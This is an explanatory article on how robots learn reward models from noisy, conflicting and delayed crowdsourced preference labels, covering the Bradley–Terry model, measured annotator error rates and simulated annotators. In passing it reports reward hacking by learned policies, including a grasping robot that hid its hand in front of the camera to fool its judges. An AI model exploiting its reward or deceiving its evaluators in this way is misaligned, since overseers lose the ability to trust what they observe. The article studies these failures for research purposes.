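# Noisy, conflicting and late answers when robots learn from crowdsourced human feedback

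## How does a robot learn from the judgements of a remote crowd?

Crowdsourced human feedback is a way of training robots on the judgements of many people, most of whom have no background in robotics and never see the robot in person. These people, called annotators, open a web page, look at two pictures or short videos of the robot, and choose the one that shows better behaviour. Each question is called a comparison and each answer a label. A learning algorithm turns the labels into a numerical score, and the robot then practises until its behaviour scores well. Annotators are fairly cheap and plentiful, but they make mistakes, disagree with one another and answer when it suits them, all of which can affect the robot's behaviour. Much of the research on coping with these problems uses programs in place of people, so its findings may not have been tested on real crowds.

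### Why the reward is hard to write

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each moment the robot is in some state, described by the angles of its joints, the position of a cabinet door and perhaps a camera image. It takes an action, such as setting its motor speeds, which leads to a new state. The rule that picks an action for each state is called the policy, and today it is usually a neural network. After every action the robot receives a number, the reward, which has to reflect everything the designer wants from the robot. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, with later rewards counting slightly less.

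Suppose a designer wants a robot to open a cabinet. The obvious reward is 1 once the door stands open and 0 until then. This is called a sparse reward, and a robot that starts by moving its arm at random may never earn it, because touching the handle scores the same 0 as missing it entirely. The usual remedy is a dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress but is laborious to write. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) breaks down the dense reward for this task in ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation problems. The reward has terms for the distance between hand and handle, the angle of the gripper compared with a list of hand-designed grasps, the speed of the robot's joints, the speed of the handle and how far the door has swung, plus tests that decide which stage of the task the robot has reached. It has more than 100 lines of code and more than 20 numbers to tune, and ManiSkill's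 developers spent over a month on it. On a physical robot, someone also has to find a way to measure these things. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) mentions accelerometers for detecting that a door has opened and thermal cameras for detecting pouring.

The reward can still be wrong. Mu and colleagues dropped all single-door cabinets from their tests because a robot could open them by kicking the side of the door, and it readily learned to do this even with the sparse reward. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated two-legged walker earned the maximum score from a standard hand-written reward while walking on one leg.

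Language models now do much of the work of drafting reward code. They write the code, receive a report on the policy it produced, and revise. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such systems, describes their rewards as typically far better than human-written ones. But the process is still trial and error, and policies can still exploit the scores that guide it. On a benchmark for humanoid robots, a policy that hopped while facing backwards scored about as well at "walking" as the trained policies did. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. People also still write some rewards by hand. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) includes a hand-designed reward for opening a drawer, with stages for reaching the handle, opening progress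 and completion.

### Showing and judging

A robot can also learn from demonstrations instead of a reward. Most of the crowd work that companies buy for robots in 2026 consists of providing these demonstrations. *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场* (高, 2026) describes first-person video as the collection method with the most participants, and *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) reports that the retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of it in two years from up to 600,000 people. Workers film themselves sewing or cooking, or they steer a robot from a distance, which is known in the trade as teleoperation (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). Their work differs from that of annotators, who judge what a robot has done.

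Judging a robot's behaviour is easier than demonstrating it. Most people can tell a good gait from a bad one in a four-legged robot, though few could demonstrate a good one themselves. The questions can be very simple. In an example from MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, an annotator sees one photo in which the robot has opened the kitchen cabinet and another in which it has opened the microwave, and picks the one closer to the goal. For *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) collected answers of this sort from 109 non-experts in 13 countries.

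Jain, Das and colleagues (2014) at Cornell University built *PlanIt*, an early system for collecting judgements at scale. Visitors to the website watched short videos, mostly under 15 seconds, of a simulated robot crossing living rooms and bedrooms where people were watching television, talking or working. They marked stretches of each path as good, neutral or bad, so these were ratings and not yet comparisons. The collection grew to 2,500 videos of 122 rooms.

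Jain and colleagues called the labels weak and noisy. A visitor who marked a stretch as bad did not say whom the robot had disturbed, so the algorithm had to infer it. With more visitors, the learned model sorted good paths from bad ones more accurately. In living rooms it put a pair of paths in the wrong order 17 to 19% of the time, compared with 23% for an expert's rule that counted interruptions. In bedrooms the model's error rate was 27 to 32% and the rule's was 30%, which is no clear gain. These errors were measured against the visitors' own labels, so they show how well the model predicted the crowd's judgements. The group also ran the model on a physical PR2 robot. Without the model, the robot took the shortest path and blocked a person's view of a football match.

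### The learning loop

The design that most later work follows comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Its general name is preference-based reinforcement learning, and it runs in a circle:

1. The robot acts under its current policy, which at the start is random, and the system records what happens.
2. Software cuts short clips out of the recording, one to two seconds long in this case, and sends them to annotators in pairs.
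3. An annotator picks the better clip, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". The system throws the "can't tell" answers away.
4. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from all the labels so far to give each moment of behaviour a score.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise that score. The new policy behaves differently, and its behaviour supplies new clips.

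These steps overlap, so the robot keeps practising while people answer, and the reward model keeps learning from the answers received so far. This keeps the human work manageable. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the robot did, and the reward model scored the rest.

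Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially for moving robots. People also need to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the team used only labels from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the task and the policy exploited the gap. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

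### From labels to a score

A label says only that one clip beat another. To get a score out of it, the algorithm needs an assumption about how scores produce choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's score of the state and action at time $t$, and let the score of a whole clip be the sum

$$\hat R(A) = \sum_{t \in A} \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

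The model then puts the chance that an annotator prefers clip A to clip B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}.$$

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the chance that a person prefers A to B is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 103 and 102 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

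Training runs the formula backwards. It looks for scores that make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum_{(A,B)} \Big[\, \mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A) \,\Big],$$

where $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$ if the annotator chose A, the reverse if the annotator chose B, and both are ½ for a tie. In the example, a label for A adds $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss. A label for B adds about 1.31. Training changes the network so as to bring the total down, which after a label for B means moving the two scores closer together or swapping their order.

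The Bradley–Terry formula allows for one kind of mistake. It assumes that people often choose wrongly when two clips are nearly as good as each other, and almost never when the gap is wide. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for algorithms that learn from preferences, points out that using the formula amounts to assuming a teacher whose choices are random in this way, and that the learner has no information about the kind or degree of a teacher's bias. Real people also make mistakes on easy questions, if only by hitting the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance that an annotator will prefer a given clip can therefore never exceed 95%, however large the gap. Nothing in the formula depends on who gave a label or when it arrived.

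### PEBBLE

Each batch of new labels changes the reward model, and so changes what the policy is trained to maximize. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience and then discard it. These algorithms handle changing rewards well but need an enormous amount of practice. Other algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so they need far less practice, but each stored moment carries a reward from an earlier version of the reward model.

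In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues fixed this by rescoring all the stored experience whenever the reward model changes. They also let the robot explore for a while before anyone answers a question, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. An untrained robot mostly twitches, which gives people little reason to prefer one clip over another. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 labels did as well as the same learning algorithm given the true reward.

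Those labels came from a program. Lee and colleagues also acted as human trainers themselves, using 200 comparisons to teach the walker to use both legs. The results are good evidence that the algorithm works with careful, well-informed labels, but not that it works with labels from a crowd. Many later methods for handling bad labels start from PEBBLE and change how it treats the labels it receives.

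### Where people fall short of programs

The program in such experiments is a simulated annotator that picks whichever clip earned more under the simulated task's hand-coded reward, called the reference reward. Christiano and colleagues ran both kinds of annotator on the same eight simulated robot tasks. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where people did clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions told them to prefer a robot standing upright, which turned out to be a helpful hint. The evidence for this comparison is thin, because each human result is a single run, against an average of five for the program, and for two of the eight tasks the human was one of the researchers.

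On seven Atari video games, human labels did about as well as the program's labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as the program's did with 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to human error, inconsistency between contractors labelling the same run, or the uneven rate at which contractors worked. They ran no experiment to separate these causes. For the robots, the only direct evidence of such problems is a remark about Hopper, a one-legged machine, whose irregular progress they attribute to one contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule.

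Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues later compared a crowd's labels with synthetic ones on three simulated movement tasks, and found that the two could lead to similar performance even without agreeing strongly. Still, researchers have since worked on the faults that Christiano and colleagues suspected, namely error, disagreement and delay.

An **error** is a label that reverses the correct one, which in simulation is determined by the reference reward. The probability of an error is the flip rate, ε. The rate in real crowds has to be measured, but the kind of error matters as much as the rate. A *random error* is unrelated to what the clips show, as when an annotator looks away or presses the wrong arrow key. Collecting more labels tends to cancel out random errors. A *systematic error* recurs for certain behaviours or certain annotators, and more labels of the same sort only reinforce it. In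 OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it and would fool anyone watching from that angle. Beliefs can have a similar effect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that what people think a machine is capable of significantly changes which behaviour they prefer.

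**Disagreement** means that different annotators give different labels to the same comparison. It may come from error or from people wanting different things from a robot. When two researchers rated videos for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed its task, but only at 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. Two raters are very few, but lower agreement on naturalness is expected because it is partly a matter of taste, while completion is mostly a matter of fact.

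**Delay** covers problems with the timing of feedback. Feedback is asynchronous when labels arrive while the robot keeps learning, at times it does not control. Christiano and colleagues planned to collect a quarter of the labels for their robot tasks before training began and the rest at a gradually falling rate, so that the reward model would keep up with new behaviour, but contractors followed this plan only approximately. If a hundred answers arrive in one hour, they all concern what the robot was doing around then, and other behaviour goes unjudged. If an answer arrives late, the policy may have changed in the meantime. The label is then stale, meaning that it concerns behaviour produced by an earlier version of the policy. A stale label can be correct about a way of walking that the robot no longer uses.

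## How often do annotators err, and in what ways?

Measured error rates for human annotators range from 5% to 60%, depending on who gave the labels, what they watched and what the researchers counted as an error. The lower figures come from video games, where the score gives a fairly clear standard for judging labels. The highest figures come from a simulated robot hand, and it is doubtful whether they measure error at all.

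### Error rates in video games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports the lowest error rate, with between 5 and 10% of labels wrong. The annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. They compared 1.7-second game clips and were told to judge only the outcome they could see.

Ibarz and colleagues distinguish mislabelling from having different goals from the game's designers. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although dying costs no points. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The 5 to 10% error rate presumably leaves out choices like these, since Ibarz and colleagues attribute it to random mistakes, though they do not explain how they recognised a mistake.

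Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, found much higher error rates on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. For each of eight Atari games, they took 12 recordings of a program playing and showed them to workers in pairs, side by side. Workers chose the better performance or said they were unsure. Brown and colleagues collected six answers per pair and used the majority answer as the label. They dropped pairs that had no majority or a majority for "unsure".

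The majority was wrong on 12% of the remaining pairs in Breakout, 37% in Beam Rider and 41% in Enduro, a racing game. In the other five games, it was wrong on 15 to 24%. Brown and colleagues regarded these figures as a worst case, partly because some workers may have clicked at random to finish the job.

Individual workers' error rates, however, were probably even higher, because a majority vote removes some errors. Suppose workers err independently and nobody answers "unsure". Each worker would then have to be wrong about 40% of the time for a majority of six to be wrong 24% of the time, as in the game Q\*bert. For the majority to be wrong 12% of the time, as in Breakout, each worker would have to be wrong on about a third of the pairs. If the workers tended to make the same mistakes, voting would have helped less, and their individual rates would be closer to the majority's.

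This matters because robot researchers have used the figures. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) cite Brown and colleagues' range as 12 to 37%, which leaves out Enduro. Guided by that range, they simulated crowds judging walking and running robots and gave most annotators error rates between 15 and 40%. These simulated annotators may well be more reliable than the workers behind the original figures.

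### Experts who contradict the reward

The highest error rates come from a task in which a simulated hand must turn a pen to a target position. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, checked two sets of human labels for this task against the reference reward. The reward contradicted 60% of the labels in pen-human, whose clips come from human demonstrations, and 55% in pen-cloned, whose clips come from a policy trained to copy demonstrations. Yang and colleagues call the labels exceptionally noisy and say the noise limited their method's performance on the task.

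These labels belong to a collection that Kim, Park and colleagues published in *Preference Transformer* (2023). *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An and colleagues, 2023), which used the same pen labels, reports 100 per set. The labels did not come from a crowd, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes the annotators as domain experts who followed specific criteria. Kim and colleagues labelled the walking, navigation and grasping tasks in their paper themselves, because they expected crowd labels to be noisy and their own to be clean.

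Random answers would contradict the reward 50% of the time, so the experts appear to have done worse than chance. This may partly be luck. If the labels were unrelated to the reward, the true rate would be 50%, but a set of 100 labels would still have a rate of 55% or more about one time in five, and 60% or more about one time in 35. Swapped labels in the stored data could also push the rate above 50%.

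But if the error rate really is above 50%, and the data are in order, carelessness cannot explain it, because carelessness alone can raise the rate only to 50%. Annotators must also be responding to something in the clips that tends to go with a lower reward. They might, for example, prefer a hand that holds the pen securely to one that gets it closer to the target but is about to drop it. Nobody has shown that this happened with the pen, but there is good evidence of it in other tasks from the same collection.

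### When a contradiction is not a mistake

Kim and colleagues' annotators watched three-second clips and followed written instructions. For a two-legged walker, they were to prefer the robot that went further, but to mark down one that was about to fall, slipped or walked on one leg, even if it had gone further. The reference reward for this task increases with forward speed, adds a bonus for staying upright and subtracts a penalty for effort, but it has no term for walking on one leg. An annotator who correctly followed the instructions and marked down a fast robot for walking on one leg therefore contradicted the reward.

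The same thing happened with a four-legged robot (an "ant") in a maze. In one comparison, the human chose a clip in which the robot was still on its feet, while a simulated annotator chose one in which it had flipped over but was nearer the goal. Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement between people and the simulated annotator on all their tasks, and concluded that tests with simulated annotators can be misleading.

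The training results suggest that the human labels were still informative. On hopping and walking tasks, a standard reward model produced policies that scored 80 on average with the program's labels and only 62 with human labels. With Kim and colleagues' own reward model, which takes into account what happened earlier in a clip, the averages were 80 with the program's labels and 84 with human labels. Results varied a lot between runs, so the small lead for human labels means little. But much of the apparent noise in the human labels seems to have been information that the standard model could not use.

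Even these scores come from the reference reward. If annotators prefer a steady gait to a fast one and the robot learns to walk steadily, it will lose points for speed, and the experiment will record a worse result. The instructions An and colleagues gave annotators for a simulated kitchen robot show a milder version of the problem. Annotators were told to prefer the robot that completed more of its assigned jobs and, in a tie, the one that did fewer unassigned jobs, such as turning on a burner. The reference reward neither adds nor deducts points for turning on a burner that wasn't assigned, so the tied robots get the same score.

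Researchers still use reference rewards because they supply a correct answer to every comparison at no cost. People will usually accept that answer for a task such as pressing a button, where there is little to judge except whether the robot succeeded. For tasks where posture, safety or smoothness matters, annotators may contradict the reference reward because they made a mistake or because they have a different opinion. Separating the two requires knowing what the annotators were trying to judge.

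Agreement between people can be measured without a reference reward, but few figures exist for robots. The correlations in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rest on two raters. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) has a larger set of human judgements, with 612 comparisons of policies on physical robot arms at seven universities. An evaluator set up a scene, ran two policies on the same task without knowing which was which, and scored each one's progress from 0 to 100. The evaluator then chose the better policy, by whatever standard seemed right, and wrote down the reason.

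Unlike labels alone, the written reasons can show what people were judging. However, only the person who ran each comparison judged it, so the labels do not show how often two people would agree. The evaluators also stood next to the robot, unlike a remote crowd watching clips.

Atreya and colleagues also note that correct labels can look like errors. One policy may be better at picking things up and another at opening drawers. If labels from both tasks are pooled, some favour the first policy and some the second, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model treats the conflict as noise. Very hard tasks have a similar effect, because both policies fail and annotators have little basis for preferring either. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms to the model for the difficulty of each type of task and how well each policy suits it.

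### The B-Pref annotator

Human labels are slow to collect and, as the pen data show, hard to mark as right or wrong. Most experiments therefore use a program with faults built in. The standard design comes from *B-Pref*, and both Chhan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues borrowed from it. The program knows the reference reward $r$ and answers a comparison between clips A and B in four steps:

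1. It adds up the reward in each clip. If neither total reaches a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it skips the question, as a person might when both clips are hopeless.
2. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it calls the clips equal.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with the odds favouring the one it values more.
4. It reverses its choice with probability ε, to imitate an accidental slip.

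The odds in the third step come from a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with two extra settings, β and γ:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_A - G_B)}}, \qquad G_A = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^A, a_t^A).$$

$H$ is the number of time steps in a clip, and $G_B$ is the same sum for clip B. β is the annotator's rationality. At β = 0 the annotator picks either clip with equal probability, and as β grows the annotator becomes more likely to pick the clip with the higher value. γ, which is at most 1, discounts the early part of the clip to imitate people who mostly remember how a clip ended. The last step has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a step that comes ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last.

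Once slips are included, the chance of a label for A is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P(A \succ B) + \varepsilon\,\big(1 - P(A \succ B)\big).$$

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of water and each clip has three steps. In clip A, the arm moves well but spills some water at the end, earning rewards of 1, 1 and 0.2. In clip B, it starts clumsily and finishes well, earning 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The totals are 2.2 and 1.7, so A is better by the reference reward. If the skip threshold is 1 and the equal threshold is 0.3, the annotator neither skips the question nor declares a tie, because clip A's total is above 1 and the totals differ by 0.5.

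With β = 2 and no discounting (γ = 1), the annotator prefers A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A slip rate of ε = 0.1 lowers this to 68%.

Now suppose γ is 0.5. This discounts earlier steps much more than the value in *B-Pref* does, but it makes the effect visible in three steps. The weights become ¼, ½ and 1, so A is worth 0.95 and B is worth 1.3. The annotator now prefers A only 33% of the time, or 37% once slips are included. It therefore contradicts the reference reward on this comparison 63% of the time, although it slips on only one answer in ten. Many people would also choose B, since clip A ends with water on the floor.

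*B-Pref* defines six standard annotators. The first is perfect, and each of the others has one setting changed.

| Annotator | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs mainly when the clips are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer to one comparison in ten |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | Declines to answer when both clips are poor |
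| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | Declares a tie when the clips are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |

Changing one setting at a time isolates the effect of each fault, but a real person is likely to have several at once. So Chhan and colleagues gave each member of their simulated crowds a different combination of settings, drawing β between 0.1 and 10, γ between 0.98 and 1, and ε between 0 and 0.2.

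Of these settings, only ε can be read directly as an error rate, and even ε equals the overall flip rate only if the annotator is otherwise perfect, as the Mistake annotator is. The effect of β depends on the size of the rewards, so two experiments can use the same β and have very different error rates. An annotator with β = 1 is almost never wrong if the rewards of two clips typically differ by 10 points, but is wrong almost half the time if they typically differ by 0.1.

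Another limitation of the design matters more for robots. The *B-Pref* annotator is a program that reads the reward directly from the simulator, so its error rate doesn't depend on the camera angle. People have to work out what the robot did from a video, and a hand held between the object and the camera can look like a grasp, as it did to OpenAI's annotators. They will get such a comparison wrong much more often than one filmed from the side.

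### Errors that depend on the clips

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the name feature-dependent noise for errors that are more likely on some clips than on others. In place of a single flip rate ε, they use a function $N(A,B)$, which gives the probability of a reversed label for each particular pair. If $T_o(A \succ B)$ is the chance that an annotator without this fault prefers A, the chance for the faulty annotator is

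$$T_n(A \succ B) = T_o(A \succ B)\,\big[1 - N(A,B)\big] + T_o(B \succ A)\,N(A,B).$$

If $N$ is the same for every pair, this is the ordinary flip rate. Li and colleagues propose several ways for $N$ to vary.

In *trajectory-similarity noise*, annotators are more likely to err when two clips are alike. Imagine that a robot lifts a mug twice, with its fingers a few millimetres lower the second time, and that only the lower grip is secure. Many people would miss the difference. One formula that Li and colleagues suggest is

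$$N(A,B) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{1}{D^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the clips' recorded states and actions. The error rate is about 6% at a distance of 4, 25% at a distance of 2, and 100% at a distance of 1 or less.

The last of these figures is hard to reconcile with human behaviour, because someone who cannot see any difference will guess and be right half the time. The formula also uses the robot's recorded movements, which the annotator never sees. When the camera hides the grasp, two clips can look identical even though their recordings differ. Li and colleagues mention that $D$ could instead be measured between summaries that a neural network makes of the clips, and a network that worked from the video would come closer to what a person sees.

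In *trajectory-feature noise*, errors depend on a particular feature of the movement. Li and colleagues use torque, the turning force in the robot's joints, because large changes in torque can make a robot look unstable. An arm that jerks while putting a plate in the right place might lose to one that smoothly puts it in the wrong place. If Δ is the average size of the torques in clip A minus the average in clip B, the formula is

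$$N(A,B) = \sigma\big(\beta \ln(1+|\Delta|)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here β sets the strength of the effect and is unrelated to rationality. Li and colleagues set it to 1, so the error rate is 80% if A's torques are larger by 3 and 20% if B's are larger by 3. This fits the idea badly, because swapping the two clips changes the error rate from 80% to 20%, although Li and colleagues assume that the order makes no difference. Two equally smooth clips also get an error rate of 50%, when they should be the easy case.

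To create *margin-dependent noise*, the experimenter ranks all pairs by the gap between the two scores predicted by the learner's own reward model, then reverses the labels on the pairs with the smallest gaps. With 1,000 labels and a noise rate of 20%, the 200 closest pairs get the wrong label. Two clips of a drawer opening, with predicted scores of 4.1 and 4.0, would probably be among them.

Margin-dependent noise is harsher than the Bradley–Terry model because it makes every label for such close calls wrong, while under Bradley–Terry those labels split almost evenly. It also depends on the reward model's current predictions, which no annotator knows. It is better understood as a stress test for learning algorithms than as a description of how people err. A hybrid version combines the gap in predicted scores with one of the other measures, such as similarity, so that errors concentrate on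 pairs that are hard in both ways.

Li and colleagues applied these kinds of noise to simulated annotators at overall rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. The pattern of errors mattered as well as the rate, because software that removes random errors missed some of the patterned ones.

*Language-model noise* comes from a model's own mistakes rather than a formula. The experimenter asks a language model, or a model that also takes images, to compare the clips and uses its answers as labels without correcting them. Li and colleagues expect such models to favour whatever is conspicuous. For example, a model might choose a clip in which the gripper hovers beside a bright red handle over one in which the drawer has opened slightly. Li and colleagues found that the models' errors had similar characteristics to feature-dependent noise, and took this as a sign that language models can stand in for human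 annotators. But they compared the errors with noise they had simulated themselves, so the result does not establish that people make the same mistakes.

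## What do wrong labels do to the learned reward and to the robot?

Random errors shrink the differences between the reward model's scores but leave their order intact, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With unlimited labels, a robot could therefore learn from quite a careless crowd. In practice, a small share of wrong labels can do a lot of damage, because labels are few, some errors recur, and training steers the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

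### How random flips change the scores

Suppose careful annotators would prefer clip A to clip B with probability $p$, and each label then has the same chance ε of being reversed. A label for A can come about in two ways. Either the judgement favours A and no flip occurs, or the judgement favours B and a flip turns it into a label for A. Adding the two probabilities gives the share of labels for A that the learner observes:

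$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.74. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two clips' scores equals the log-odds of the preference, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$. The true gap is therefore $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.20. A reward model trained as if every label were correct learns a gap of $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or 1.05, less than half the true gap.

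To see why the order survives, subtract one half from both sides:

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

While ε is below one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so the better clip still gets most of the labels. At exactly one half, every pair splits evenly and the labels give no information about which clip is better. Above one half, every preference reverses.

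Flipped labels shrink wide score gaps more than narrow ones. At a flip rate of 20%, no clip can win more than 80% of the labels, so a true gap of 5 shrinks to 1.36, only slightly more than the 1.05 left from a gap of 2.2. This can mislead a policy, because the policy maximises a sum of scores. Suppose a robot delivers cups, and a clumsy delivery scores 2.2 points less than a clean one, while a dropped cup scores 5 points less. Dropping one cup to avoid two clumsy deliveries loses 5 points and gains 4.4, which lowers the total. With the shrunken gaps, it loses 1.36 and gains 2.1, so it appears to raise the total. Labels that compare clumsy deliveries directly with dropped cups would correct part of this distortion.

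A learner with a good estimate of ε can undo the shrinkage by including the flips in its formula. Christiano and colleagues did this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Half of those are right by luck, so the flip rate is 5%. Ibarz and colleagues kept this assumption, and their loss replaces the predicted preference $P$ with $0.05 + 0.9P$, which is the formula above with ε = 0.05. The correction restores the scale of the scores but does not recover the information lost to the flips.

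### The cost in labels

Only more labels can make up for the lost information. If careful annotators would choose A over B 55% of the time, flipping 20% of the labels reduces A's share to 53%, so its lead over an even split falls from 5 percentage points to 3. Because the random error in a measured percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, detecting the smaller lead takes (5/3)², or about 2.8, times as many labels. In general, with a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, a label about a close pair carries $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much information as one without flips.

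| Flip rate ε | Share of labels for A when p = 0.9 | Learned gap | Labels needed for close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

As the flip rate rises, the number of labels needed grows slowly at first and then steeply. At a flip rate of 10%, a thousand labels are worth 640 clean ones, but at 40% they are worth only 40. The increase is even larger when measuring a wide gap between two clips precisely. With $p$ at 0.9 and 20% flips, this takes about six times as many labels as it would with clean ones, although a handful will usually show which clip is better.

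These figures assume that errors are random and that the learner averages over many labels. Neither assumption is safe in practice.

### Memorised mistakes

Researchers usually collect one label per comparison, so the reward model has to average out errors across similar clips, and there may be few of these. In *B-Pref*, the smallest budget for the simulated walking tasks was 500 labels, while the reward models had three layers of 256 units, or more than 100,000 adjustable weights. A network of that size can fit a wrong label individually instead of averaging it with the labels on similar clips.

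Suppose an annotator presses the wrong key and marks a clip in which the robot stumbles as the better of two. The label adds a lot to the loss as long as the stumbling clip has the lower score. Training can reduce the loss by rewarding a feature peculiar to that clip, such as the angle of the left knee. Every later clip with the same knee angle then gets a score that is too high. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a general review of crowdsourcing methods, says that noisy labels harm deep networks by causing this kind of overfitting, which leads to poor performance on new data.

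Ibarz and colleagues guarded against overfitting by keeping about 37% of their labels out of training. When the reward model's loss on these held-out labels rose more than 50% above its loss on the training labels, the software strengthened a penalty on large weights. This check can reveal that the model has memorised isolated mistakes, since doing so doesn't help it predict the held-out labels, but it cannot reveal a systematic error that appears in both sets.

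Discouraging memorisation also has a drawback, because very similar clips sometimes deserve opposite labels. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that drives straight and comfortably. Most people would prefer it to a car that weaves but avoids pedestrians, but they would choose the weaving car if the first car failed to avoid a pedestrian in an otherwise identical clip. A label that conflicts with those on similar clips may therefore be a mistake, or it may be the only record of a fatal fault, and a network flexible enough to learn the fault can also memorise the mistake.

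Kang and colleagues also varied the number and quality of simulated labels for a walking robot. PEBBLE was brittle when the labels were very noisy, but on this task having too few labels seemed to hurt it more than having poor ones.

### Errors that recur

More labels do not help when annotators keep making the same mistake. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the illusory grasp, where the hand is merely in front of the camera, to a hand that has almost reached the object. Ten labels will split about 8 to 2, and a thousand about 800 to 200. The extra labels only strengthen the evidence for giving the illusory grasp a higher reward.

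When a comparison contains the illusion, people give the wrong answer more than half the time, even if the overall flip rate is low. If one comparison in 50 contains the illusion, these mistakes add only 1.6 percentage points to the overall flip rate, so that rate is a poor measure of the harm they do.

The error rate can also make labels look worse than they are. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, label images from a simulated task in which a cart balances a rod. It was wrong 46% of the time, not much better than guessing. But the policy trained on its labels scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random (higher is better). Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, and confusing two almost equally good states does little harm to the policy.

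Results from the racing game Enduro fit this explanation. The game's clips often differ by a single point, and Ibarz and colleagues' reward model failed to reproduce many of the labels for such pairs. But it learned to give crashes low scores, and the policy played well.

Wrong labels on close calls can still do harm. Li and colleagues also reversed 40% of the labels for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy scored 309 on average with random flips, but only 2 with margin-dependent noise, which targets the closest calls. On a walking task, the same two patterns gave 120 and 113, so the difference depends on the task. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the learner used a filter designed to remove random errors, so the results partly reflect how well the filter worked.

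### Maximising a flawed reward

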